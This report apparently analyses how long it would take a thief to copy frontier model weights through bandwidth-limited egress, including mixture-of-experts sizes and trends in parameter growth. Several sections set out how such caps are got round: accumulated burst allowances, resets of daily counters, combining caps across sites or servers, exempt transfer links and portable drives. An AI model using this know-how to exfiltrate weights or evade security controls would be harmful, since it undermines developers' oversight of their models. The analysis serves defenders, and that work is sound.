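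If the three errors are independent, they are unlikely to all reach their extremes in the same direction. The usual way to combine independent errors like these is to add the squares of the factors' logarithms, take the square root and convert back. That gives a factor of about 4.4, or a range of 6 to 121 days. This narrower range is reasonable for a forecast, but for a security decision the 2.3 days deserves more weight. A skilled intruder would probably both shrink the weights more and fill more of the traffic, so errors that favour the thief may well occur together.

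*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post that accompanies *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, estimates that OpenAI outputs about 1 TB of text a day. A cap has to allow that much output, so a 1 TB model could be copied out in one day. The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handles about 1 trillion tokens a day. At 2 bytes per token, that is 2 TB, but the post mistakenly gives 500 GB. The post then assumes that half of the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. With the multiplication corrected, OpenAI's output would be 4 TB a day, and the model could be copied out in 6 hours.

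A commenter on the post, also using OpenRouter's numbers, estimated that only about 10% of tokens were output. That brings the corrected figure down to 0.8 TB a day and the time back up to 30 hours. So the post's answer of one day may be about right, but only because two errors nearly cancel.

Doubling the size has the same effect on the transfer time as halving the cap or the usable fraction, so the input that matters most is the one that is least well known. A developer's own security staff can look up the file size and the cap, but the usable fraction could be anywhere from 0.5% to 95%, a 190-fold range. Their next largest unknown is how far a thief could shrink the weights. For outsiders, the largest unknown is usually the cap. Anthropic has not published its cap, and the rates in the table of transfer times differ by a factor of 100,000, compared with a factor of 40 for the sizes.

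### Caps that allow bursts

The formula treats the cap as a constant rate. Real traffic has peaks, though, and many rate limiters let data through faster for a short time as long as the average stays within the limit. A common design works like a savings account. Permission to send data builds up at a steady rate, up to some maximum, and every byte sent uses some of it. After a quiet period, the saved allowance can leave at the full speed of the line. From then on, the steady rate applies:

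**transfer time ≈ (transfer size − saved allowance) ÷ steady rate**

A 10 Mb/s cap allows 108 GB a day, so copying 1.56 TB of weights takes 14.4 days. If the limiter lets up to one day's unused allowance build up, the time falls to 13.4 days, which is a minor difference. If it lets 30 days' allowance build up, the total is 3.2 TB, twice the size of the model. The thief could then copy the whole model over a 10 Gb/s line in 21 minutes without the month's average exceeding the cap. A safe limit on the saved allowance is a small share of the model's size, such as 1%, which would let bursts shorten the theft by only 1%.

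A daily volume budget can fail in a similar way. A budget of 1 TB a day averages 93 Mb/s, and at that constant rate 1.56 TB takes 37 hours. But if the counter resets at midnight, 1 TB could leave just before midnight and the other 0.56 TB just after. The whole theft would again take 21 minutes over a 10 Gb/s line.

A theft that needs *n* daily budgets must last at least *n* − 2 full days. Karvonen's example needs 2,000 budgets, so the loss of two days is negligible, but a theft that needs only two budgets has no guaranteed delay. A counter that always covers the most recent 24 hours would guarantee *n* − 1 days, and a per-second limit avoids the problem.

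*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that stealing a private 100-megabyte adapter from a system that sends out 1 gigabyte a day would take 2.4 hours. That is correct if the system sends data at an even rate. If only the daily total is capped, a 1 Gb/s line could carry the adapter out in less than a second.

### Several sites with the same model

When several sites hold copies of the same model, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different part from each, so the total rate is the sum of the sites' caps. Ten sites capped at 10 Mb/s each allow 100 Mb/s in total, which cuts the time to copy 1.56 TB from 14 days to 35 hours. The developer would have to lower each site's cap to 1 Mb/s to bring the time back to 14 days.

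Caps on individual servers are less effective when the weights are split across many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* mentions the possibility of 10,000 servers each leaking a ten-thousandth of the weights. At a cap of 1 Mb/s per server, one server would need 144 days to send 1.56 TB, but 10,000 servers could send it in 21 minutes.

Thiergart and colleagues would allow a developer to run several Weight Enclaves at different facilities if no network connects them directly. If all the enclaves hold the same model, the limit on each must account for both the number of enclaves and the model's size.

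When data has to pass through several capped boundaries in turn, as in Greenblatt's nested design, the tightest cap determines the rate. Splitting a model between sites, with no complete copy at any of them, can also slow a thief down. If each of two sites holds half of a 1.56 TB model, and their caps are 10 Mb/s and 1 Mb/s, copying the half behind the tighter cap takes 72 days. Adding the caps together would give an estimate of only 13 days, which is safe in that it doesn't overstate the time a thief needs, but such estimates can be far too short.

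A thief who copies the weights slowly also needs pieces taken weeks apart to fit together. Greenblatt suggests regularly reordering the units inside the model, which changes where each weight is stored but not the model's answers. The thief would then have to undo every reordering or use more bandwidth. Greenblatt presents this as an inconvenience for attackers, and a capable one might be able to put the pieces back in order, so it would be unwise to assume that it lengthens the transfer.

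### Theft that does not use the capped connection

An egress cap limits only network transfers, and a pocket-sized portable drive can hold several terabytes. Copying 1.56 TB to one at 1 gigabyte per second takes 26 minutes. Carrying one full 4 TB drive out of the building each day would move as much data as a line running constantly at 370 Mb/s.

The guards and searches in Greenblatt's proposal are meant to stop people from carrying the weights out on storage devices. In his strictest version, the data centre has one entrance, only people may leave once training has begun, and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He concedes that some storage devices could still get through. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people to be present at all times in areas housing the protected systems.

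The draft also creates a physical route out, because encrypted drives carry any transfer too large for the cap. An encryption key protects these drives, but it is small enough to pass through even a very tight cap. The draft emphasises two-person approval for operations involving such keys. The model's size gives no protection against someone who obtains both the drive and the key.

A cap also slows approved copies over the network. A developer that trains a model in one place and serves it from several others has to copy the weights to those sites. Moving 1.56 TB in an hour takes about 3.5 Gb/s, more than 2,000 times the 1.6 Mb/s cap that would make a theft take 90 days. The developer has to move the weights on drives, wait for the slow transfer, or exempt a connection from the cap. An intruder who gained control of an exempt connection could take the model in an hour, however tight the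 cap was on everything else.

This situation is likely to be common. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights were presumably in several environments. Anthropic's 2025 report on its security measures requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, and its examples include multi-factor authentication, audit logs and approval for access. Bandwidth limits are not among the examples, though these are not presented as a complete list. If even one environment with the full weights had no cap, the capacity of its line would determine how quickly a thief could copy the model.

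The same report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work. This refers to the security programme in general, so it is not evidence that the egress cap had exceptions. Anthropic has a separate control that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. That would help with approved copies, because it restricts where the data can go, not how fast it moves.

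The formula gives the minimum time for a theft through the capped connections when the usable fraction is 1 and the size is that of the smallest workable copy. The minimum across all routes is the time for the fastest one. For a 1.56 TB model, lowering the cap from 100 Mb/s to 1.6 Mb/s lengthens a remote theft from 35 hours to 90 days, which is a large gain against an attacker who has no one inside the building. Lowering it further to 0.4 Mb/s would lengthen the theft to a year, but it would not slow a theft through an exempt connection that can carry the model in an hour, or on a drive that takes 26 minutes to fill. A developer with either of those gaps would gain more by closing it than by lowering the cap again.

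## Mixture-of-experts models: why total size counts and active size does not

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it uses only 104 billion of them, under 4%, to process any one token. Nearly all the rest belong to experts that the token does not pass through. Developers usually publish both numbers, and the total is the right one for estimating how long a theft would take. At 4.25 bits per parameter, 104 billion parameters come to 55 GB, which would take about 12 hours to copy over a link capped at 10 Mb/s. Copying the whole model over the same link would take about two weeks.

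### How a layer routes a token

Each token passes through 93 layers in Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's model card lists one of them as dense, meaning that every token uses all of its weights. Each of the other 92 has its own 896 experts, which makes 82,432 in the whole model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* summarises the configuration file, which implies these steps in each of the 92 layers:

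1. The token arrives from the attention part of the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers.
2. A small set of weights called the router gives each of the 896 experts a score for this token.
3. The model picks the 16 experts with the highest scores, after a correction that spreads the work more evenly.
4. The layer compresses the token to 3,584 numbers and sends it to those 16 experts. Each expert has three matrices of about 11 million weights.
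5. The layer adds up the 16 results, with higher-scoring experts counting for more, and expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers.
6. Two further experts, which process every token and are called shared experts, contribute their own results.

The token then moves to the next layer, where another router chooses from another 896 experts. After 92 such layers, it has used 16 × 92 = 1,472 of the 82,432 experts, or 1.8%.

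The compression in step 4 comes from *LatentMoE* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA. Halving the length of the list also halves the size of each expert, but *LatentMoE* doubles both the number of experts and the number chosen for each token. The total number of weights therefore stays about the same, and so does the time it takes to copy the model.

### Why a working copy needs every expert

The argument for basing transfer time on total parameters has four steps:

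1. Any expert may matter for some token, and nobody knows which ones a text will use until the model processes it.
2. A working copy therefore needs all the experts.
3. Transfer time is proportional to the number of bytes, so in a given number format it follows total parameters.
4. The computing cost of a token depends on the weights it passes through, so it follows active parameters.

The last two points are uncontroversial. In describing how to run Alibaba's Qwen3.8, NVIDIA writes that serving costs "track active parameters, not the full 2.4T parameters". *RAZOR* (2026), a paper on removing experts, points out that using only a few experts at a time does not reduce the storage needed for all of them.

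Any expert may matter, even in a fairly short reply. If Kimi K3 chose experts evenly and at random, a 100-token reply would use more than four fifths of them, and a 500-token reply would miss only about 10 of the 82,432. Real routing is less even, because similar tokens tend to go to similar experts. But idle experts waste memory, so developers train their models to spread the work. Moonshot AI does this for Kimi K3 by calculating a correction for each expert from the distribution of router scores, as *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains. The Chinese company DeepSeek also discourages extreme imbalance within a single text, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

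In each of the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula, rather than a learned router, assigns each token in the vocabulary to six of the layer's 384 experts. If the formula spreads tokens evenly, deleting one expert from one of these layers would affect about 2,000 of the model's 129,280 possible tokens every time they appeared.

A busy service needs nearly all the experts at every step because it handles many conversations together. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions that produces the next token for 64 conversations at once. Each conversation uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, but together they would use about 87% of them on average.

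### Total and active parameters in published models

The table compares six open models. The first three are history, and the other three are from 2026.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts chosen per layer | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (historical) | 141 billion | 39 billion | 2 of 8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (historical) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 18 |
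| Kimi K2 (historical) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 8 of 384 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 6 of 384 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | 27 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 10 of 512 | 25 |

The parameter counts come from the models' developers. The French company Mistral AI gave Mixtral's in *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024), Moonshot AI gave Kimi K2's in *Kimi K2* (2025), and Alibaba's Qwen team lists Qwen3.8's on its model card. The *DeepSeek-V4* report covers both DeepSeek models because it includes V3.2, which is the same size as V3.

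Rounding and small revisions can shift the ratios slightly. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Kimi K2 at 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active, a ratio of 32. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists 1.65 trillion parameters for the August version of that model, which includes an extra module for faster replies. That total makes the ratio 34.

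The ratio of total to active parameters shows how far off an estimate of transfer time would be if someone used the active count by mistake. The estimate would be too low by a factor of 3.6 for Mixtral and by a factor of 25 to 33 for the three current models. A higher ratio does not by itself mean a longer transfer. Kimi K2 has a higher ratio than Kimi K3 but barely a third as many parameters.

The names of older models can mislead too. Mixtral 8x22B has 141 billion parameters, although its name suggests 176 billion. The total is lower because the experts share the attention layers and some other parts. Going from two active experts to all eight adds 102 billion parameters, so each expert has 17 billion and the shared parts have 5 billion. The "22B" is one expert plus the shared parts, so multiplying it by eight counts the shared parts eight times.

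Shared parts also explain why Kimi K3's ratio of total to active parameters is only 27, even though each token uses only one in 56 of its experts. Each expert has about 33 million parameters, so the 1,472 that process a token hold 49 billion. The other 55 billion active parameters are in the attention layers, the shared experts and other parts that every token uses. By the same calculation, the parts that every token uses hold about half the active parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8.

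A developer can therefore make a model much larger without making it much more expensive to run. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares two Z.ai models, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. GLM-5 has 256 experts per layer, up from 160 in GLM-4.7, which accounts for most of the growth in total parameters from 355 to 744 billion. Active parameters rose only from 32 to 40 billion. In the same number format, GLM-5 would take 2.1 times as long to copy as GLM-4.7 but uses only 1.25 times as many weights per token.

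### Comparison with a dense model

A dense model with 104 billion parameters would need roughly as much computation per token as Kimi K3. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the dense model's weights would be 55 GB and Kimi K3's would be 1.49 TB, so Kimi K3 would take about 27 times as long to copy over the same limited link.

The ratio is smaller for the published files, because most of the parts that every token uses are stored at 16 bits. The 49 billion active parameters in routed experts take up 26 GB at 4.25 bits each, and the other 55 billion take up about 110 GB at 16 bits each. A dense model with the same mixture of formats would therefore be about 136 GB, and Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take only 11 times as long to copy. The factor of 27 is the ratio of parameter counts, and it applies to bytes only if both models use the same format throughout.

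Mixture-of-experts designs help the defender by making models slower to copy, although developers adopted them to save computation. A dense model as slow to copy as Kimi K3 would have trillions of parameters and cost far more to run. A thief would also need a lot of hardware to run the stolen model at a normal speed. Even though each token uses few of the weights, all 1.56 TB should be in fast memory, which would take at least 20 chips with 80 GB each.

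Erdil estimated a closed model's size from its price and speed. A regulator who did the same could mistake the number of active parameters for the total, underestimate how long the weights would take to copy, and reject a bandwidth cap that was tight enough.

### How much ability survives when experts are missing

A model with a few experts missing can still produce text, and the missing ones may contribute little. So although any expert may matter, a working copy does not necessarily need all of them. Researchers study the deliberate removal of parts of a model, called pruning, because they want to run large models in less memory.

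Light pruning does little damage. *SHAPE* (2026) removed 20% of the experts from several models and found average scores close to the originals, and in some cases slightly higher. At 40%, performance fell further, especially on tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) pruned six models by removing individual neurons, the small units that make up an expert, and tested them on 13 tasks. Removing neurons allows finer choices about what to cut than removing whole experts.

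| Share of neurons removed from the routed experts | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95 to 101% |
| 25% | 91 to 98% |
| 50% | 83 to 88% in four models, 61% and 66% in the other two |

Qwen3 and GLM-4.7 lost the most, but in *SHAPE* a Qwen3 model was among the most resilient, at 40%. The methods and tests differ, and the exact Qwen3 model may too, but the contrast is a reason not to apply any of these percentages directly to an untested model, such as a closed frontier one.

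Losses can also be worse than an average score suggests. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) pruned DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model from 2024. One version of the pruned model averaged 53.4 on general tests and 24.9 on mathematics with 75% of its experts kept, and 39.1 and 12.9 with 50% kept. Much of the 39.1 could be guesswork, even though it is almost three quarters of the earlier average. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 47.1 to 29.1, and on the Chinese test C-Eval it fell from 47.8 to 27.9. Both tests offer four answers to each question, so random guessing would average 25.

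The effect of removing an expert also depends on which others remain. *RAZOR* found that the surviving experts can sometimes make up for the loss of one that contributed a lot, while one with a small contribution may supply something that no other expert can. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, criticise earlier methods for judging each expert separately and propose one that accounts for how experts work in combination. In tests on three models with up to 122 billion parameters, their method outperformed existing ones, especially when they removed many experts and on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Pruning is still improving, so a defender should not assume that removing experts will always harm a model as much as it does now.

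Pruning can also shrink the weights before they are sent, but it shortens the transfer only modestly. Removing half of Kimi K3's routed experts would cut the files from 1.56 TB to about 0.84 TB, since the other parts would stay the same size. At a 10 Mb/s cap, the transfer time would fall from 14.4 days to 7.8. Removing a quarter would bring it to 11 days. A defender can allow for pruning by dividing the transfer time by 2, on top of any division for a coarser number format, although a model that has gone through both may lose more ability than it would from either alone.

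The pruning studies probably overstate the value of an interrupted theft, because the researchers had the whole model and chose which parts to remove, while a transfer that defenders cut off could be missing any part. Most of Kimi K3's files appear to hold one layer each, so a thief with only the first three quarters of the files would lack entire layers, including their attention weights. That is likely to do more damage than losing a carefully chosen quarter of the experts throughout the model, though a thief with enough computing power might repair some of the damage by training what remains.

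Still, an incomplete copy may be useful. If a model missing 10% of its expert weights can keep 95% of its performance, stopping a transfer at 90% may be too late. Even half a copy could have some value. A response plan that takes almost the entire transfer time to work therefore leaves defenders too little margin.

Smaller models in the same family may be a greater concern than partial copies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In DeepSeek's tests before final training, Flash scored 90.8 on school mathematics problems and Pro scored 92.6. On a test of obscure facts, Flash scored 30.1 and Pro scored 55.2. Pro also has more active parameters, so its larger number of experts may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern fits Li's argument that facts take up more parameters than reasoning does. If a developer keeps a large and a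 small model behind one cap and wants to protect both, the cap must be tight enough to protect the small one.

### One model spread over many machines

Companies usually serve a large mixture-of-experts model from many chips at once, with different experts on different chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a group of 32 chips in four machines that processes customers' prompts. For each layer, every chip holds 8 of the 256 experts, plus a duplicate of a busy one. DeepSeek spreads the experts over 144 chips in 18 machines to produce the replies, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Each of these chips holds only two routed experts per layer, plus copies of the shared expert and the attention weights.

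An intruder who controlled one of those 18 machines could reach at most 16 of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 6%. Given the pruning results, a copy with so few experts would probably be of little use. An intruder who controlled all 18 could use their combined caps. If each machine were capped at 1 Mb/s, DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB (at 8 bits per parameter) would take 62 days to copy out through one machine, but about three and a half days through all 18.

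Duplicate experts do not lengthen the transfer. DeepSeek keeps 288 experts per layer in memory, but 32 of them are duplicates, so a thief needs to copy only 256. An estimate based on the memory in use across all the GPUs serving the model would count some experts twice and the shared parts many times.

Tight caps on traffic between the machines would in principle confine an intruder to a small part of the model, but they would also severely slow the service. In every layer, a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 on 192 different hardware and network set-ups, and communication took up 89% of the time on average. Moonshot AI recommends running the model on groups of 64 or more chips with very fast links between them. NVIDIA says the internal links of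 one 72-chip system can carry 130 terabytes per second, enough to move all of Kimi K3 in about 12 milliseconds. The cap therefore belongs at the outer edge of the group, where far less data needs to pass.

Defenders also can't count on the experts being spread across machines. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a set-up guide for a widely used program that runs language models, splits the model across two machines in one example, but it also lists a 4-bit version that runs on eight NVIDIA Blackwell chips, as many as a single server commonly holds. An intruder who took over that server could reach every expert.

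## How growing parameter counts change the estimate

Transfer size depends on the total parameter count, which has grown unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Kimi K3 has 16 times as many. In between, leading models grew to nearly two trillion parameters and then shrank to a few hundred billion. The table lists only released models.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Basis |
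|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Developer's figure |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 1.8 trillion | Unconfirmed reports |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | about 200 billion | Erdil's estimate |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 3 trillion | Elon Musk's statement |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | Developer's figure |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Developer's figure |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Developer's figure |
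| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | Developer's figure |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | Developer's figure |

### Why models shrank after GPT-4

In his December 2024 newsletter, Erdil calculated that if the trend after GPT-3 had continued, the largest models would by then have had close to 10 trillion parameters. He instead estimated 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, were among the best open models and were smaller still, yet both performed better than the original GPT-4.

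At 16 bits per parameter, copying GPT-4's weights out through a 10 Mb/s cap would take 33 days, while copying GPT-4o's would take less than four. A developer that replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and kept the same cap would lose almost nine tenths of the delay.

Erdil attributes the move to smaller models mainly to the jump in demand after ChatGPT. The cost of training depends on the number of parameters times the amount of training text, while the cost of serving each token depends on the parameters alone. A company that expects to serve many tokens is therefore better off training a smaller model on more text. Developers also used large models to teach small ones, a technique called distillation. Around the same time, new research showed that earlier advice on dividing a training budget had favoured too many parameters and too little text.

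Two newer practices also favored smaller models. Models had begun to write out long reasoning before answering, which made fast, cheap tokens more valuable. Developers could spend computing power on generating better training text instead of training a bigger model.

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, because the correction to the training advice could happen only once and better hardware makes larger models affordable. He gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years. The first forecast is hard to score because most closed developers kept their models' sizes secret, and the second covers a period that runs into 2028.

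He also calculated that a company could already serve a model with 100 trillion parameters for about $3,000 per million tokens. He guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would give better results on most customers' budgets because they could reason for longer, though he put little weight on this. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the 100-trillion-parameter model would take 16 months to copy out over a 10 Mb/s link.

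### Open models since 2025

Mixture-of-experts designs weaken the link between a model's total size and its serving cost, and the largest open models since 2025 have all used them. When Kimi K2 appeared, Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, thought it might be the largest open model ever, comparing it with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. According to Willison's *DeepSeek releases V4 preview models*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro held the record by April 2026. Kimi K3 took it back in July. Moonshot AI says Kimi models held the record for nine of the preceding twelve months, which matches these dates.

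Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8 on 2 August and released the weights within a week, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. In *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, Chang (2026) attributes Chinese developers' push towards very large models to lower costs and enthusiastic investors.

No open release larger than Kimi K3 seems to have followed by the end of October. Mistral AI released the weights of Mistral Large 4 that month, but it has little more than a third of Kimi K3's parameters, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. On 21 October, Kimi K3 still had the highest confirmed count in a list of recent flagship models on an investor's blog, Eastmoney's *从1.6万亿到5万亿* ("From 1.6 trillion to 5 trillion"). The blog, a weak source, also mentions a rumoured Z.ai model of 2.5 to 3.5 trillion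 parameters and unannounced ambitions of 5 trillion elsewhere, but neither figure describes a released model.

### Grok: released models and plans

Elon Musk, unlike most heads of closed AI developers, often states parameter counts. His company xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes the Grok models. In November 2025 he told investors that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*.

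xAI's next models were smaller. In April 2026, the blogger alby13 (2026) reported Musk's claim that Grok 4.20 was half the size of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and a tenth the size of Claude Opus. The blog lists Sonnet at about 1 trillion parameters and Opus at about 5 trillion, which would make Grok 4.20 about 0.5 trillion. The Claude figures come from a competitor, and Anthropic has not confirmed them. In July, according to Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026), Grok 4.5 was running on a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, and Musk said that a 2-trillion-parameter successor had nearly finished its initial training.

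| Model | Parameters | Status | Time at 10 Mb/s, if stored at 4.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Released in 2025 | 15 days |
| Grok 4.20 | about 0.5 trillion | Released by April 2026 | 2.5 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Released by July 2026 | 7.4 days |
| Successor to Grok 4.5's model | 2 trillion | In training in July 2026 | 9.8 days |
| Grok 5 | 6 or 10 trillion | Planned | 30 or 49 days |

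The successor may have become Grok 4.6. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) covers that model's August release, but the matching date is the only evidence that it is the successor.

Grok 5's reported size and release date have both changed. xAI's May 2026 roadmap listed it at 10 trillion parameters, according to MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026), but in August Anna's *What Is Grok 5?* (2026) went back to roughly 6 trillion. The release date moved from early 2026 to the end of the year, and in November Musk was still describing Grok 5 as a future model.

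A bandwidth cap based on a planned model's size could be far too loose. Suppose xAI had set one in November 2025 so that copying its promised 6-trillion-parameter model would take 90 days. Grok 4.20, the model customers were using the following April, has a twelfth as many bytes in the same number format, so a thief could have copied it in seven and a half days.

### Growth of 5% a year, or 170%

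According to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up*, the research firm Omdia found that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Open releases suggest much faster growth. For example, Kimi K3 has about 170% more parameters than Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier.

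Much of the gap comes from the choice of starting point. Each row below measures growth up to Kimi K3.

| Starting model | Parameters | Average growth per year to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 58% |
| GShard (2020) | over 600 billion | under 30% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | 14% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 200 billion | about 240% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | about 170% |

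*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* gives the size of GShard, a Google research model. GShard and GPT-3 date from the same year, so the choice of whether to count research models changes the growth rate by a factor of two. The rate also depends on the sizes of older models, which are uncertain. IBTimes UK cites an estimate of around 1 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which would raise the rate in the GPT-4 row from 14% to 36%.

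Omdia's figure of 5% a year is too low to describe growth from a model the size of GPT-3. At that rate, 175 billion parameters in 2021 would have become about 220 billion by 2026, a seventh of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion. Reaching 1.6 trillion would require starting from about 1.25 trillion in 2021. Google's experimental Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters that year. Omdia may have started from a model like that, or fitted a trend through many models, including the small ones of 2024. Electronic Specifier does not list the models.

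Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at Omdia, links the slowdown in parameter growth to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Tools run on ordinary processors, which are cheaper than the chips that run the model, so developers can improve performance without adding parameters. But developers can also do both, as Moonshot AI did when it designed Kimi K3 for long agent tasks and made it larger than any earlier open model.

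The 170% rate is also a poor guide to how fast closed models grow. Part of it came from open models catching up, since none in the timeline exceeded GPT-4's reported size until Kimi K3. The rate covers only one year and one developer, and the open-model size record then appears to have gone unbroken for at least three months.

If the parameter count of the largest open model kept growing at 170% a year, it would pass 10 trillion in late 2027. At 14% a year it would take until 2036, and at 5% until 2052. A defender setting a cap today doesn't need to choose among these dates, because the cap has to protect the current model and can be revised when that model is replaced.

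### Bytes have grown more slowly than parameters

Developers have moved from storing each parameter at 16 bits to 8 and then to about 4, which has offset much of the growth in parameter counts. For example, Willison measured the Kimi K2 download at 958.52 "GB", apparently in binary units, or 1.03 TB in decimal units. In November 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which had further training but the same number of parameters. Its files took up only 594 GB, which Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, attributed to a 4-bit format. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

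| Model | Parameters | Download size | Average bits per parameter | Time at 10 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 1.03 TB | 7.9 | 9.5 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.04 trillion | 594 GB | 4.6 | 5.5 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | 14.4 days |

From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, the parameter count grew 2.7-fold, but the file size, and therefore the transfer time, grew only 1.5-fold. Between those releases came Kimi K2 Thinking, which would take 42% less time to transfer than Kimi K2 even though it was better at reasoning. Willison found that the files for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took up 595 GB, almost exactly the same as Kimi K2 Thinking's.

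The gap between parameter growth and file-size growth is larger over the six years from GPT-3 to Kimi K3. At 16 bits per parameter, GPT-3 would fill 350 GB. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters but only about 4.5 times as many bytes. GPT-4 at 16 bits would fill 3.6 TB, more than twice as much as Kimi K3. Over the same link, a thief might therefore have needed longer to copy a leading model in 2023 than to copy the largest open model of 2026.

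Changing the number format can also reverse which of two current models takes longer to copy. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.8 at 8 bits when Alibaba released it, and expected to add its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, later. At 8 bits, the weights fill 2.4 TB and take 22 days to copy at 10 Mb/s, longer than Kimi K3 takes. NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per weight, so the weights would fill about 1.35 TB and take 12.5 days, less than Kimi K3. Some parts would probably stay at higher precision, which would slightly increase the NVFP4 size and copy time.

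Lower-precision formats may not offset future growth as much as they have so far. Halving storage again would leave about 2 bits per parameter, the bottom of the 2-to-4-bit range Li cites for how much factual knowledge a parameter can hold. If developers stay near 4 bits, file size will grow about as fast as parameter count. This already happened between Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, when both grew by a factor of about 2.6 or 2.7.

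### A model with 10 trillion parameters

Ten trillion parameters is a reasonable size for a projection because it is close to the central estimate for GPT-5.5 and to the larger of the two figures for Grok 5. At 4.25 bits per parameter, such a model fills 5.3 TB, and the transfer-time formula gives 49 days at 10 Mb/s. The transfer would take 93 days at 8 bits and 185 days at 16 bits. Using 4.25 bits instead of 16 therefore saves 136 days, far more than the 14.4 days needed to copy all of Kimi K3.

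### When the cap rises with traffic

These projections hold the cap at 10 Mb/s. A service that gains customers has to send out more text, and if its cap was already tight, the developer must raise the cap. The transfer time then lengthens only if the weights grow faster than the cap. At 34 Mb/s, copying the 10-trillion-parameter model at 4.25 bits would take 14 days, the same time as copying Kimi K3 at 10 Mb/s. At 100 Mb/s it would take less than five days, and at 1 Gb/s about 12 hours.

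Serving a larger model does not in itself require a higher cap on outgoing traffic. A page of text takes up a few kilobytes whether the model that wrote it has 1 trillion parameters or 10 trillion. Traffic depends on the number of customers and how much text each one receives, so it can grow much faster or more slowly than the model.

The next table starts from Kimi K3's size and a 10 Mb/s cap in July 2026 and extends two years. The average stays at Kimi K3's level of about 4.5 bits per parameter. In the last column, the cap doubles every year to reach 40 Mb/s. The doubling is only an illustration, since real traffic could grow at any rate.

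| Parameter growth per year | Parameters in July 2028 | Time with the cap at 10 Mb/s | Time with the cap at 40 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 trillion | 16 days | 4 days |
| 14% | 3.6 trillion | 19 days | 5 days |
| 58% | 7 trillion | 36 days | 9 days |
| 170% | 20 trillion | 105 days | 26 days |

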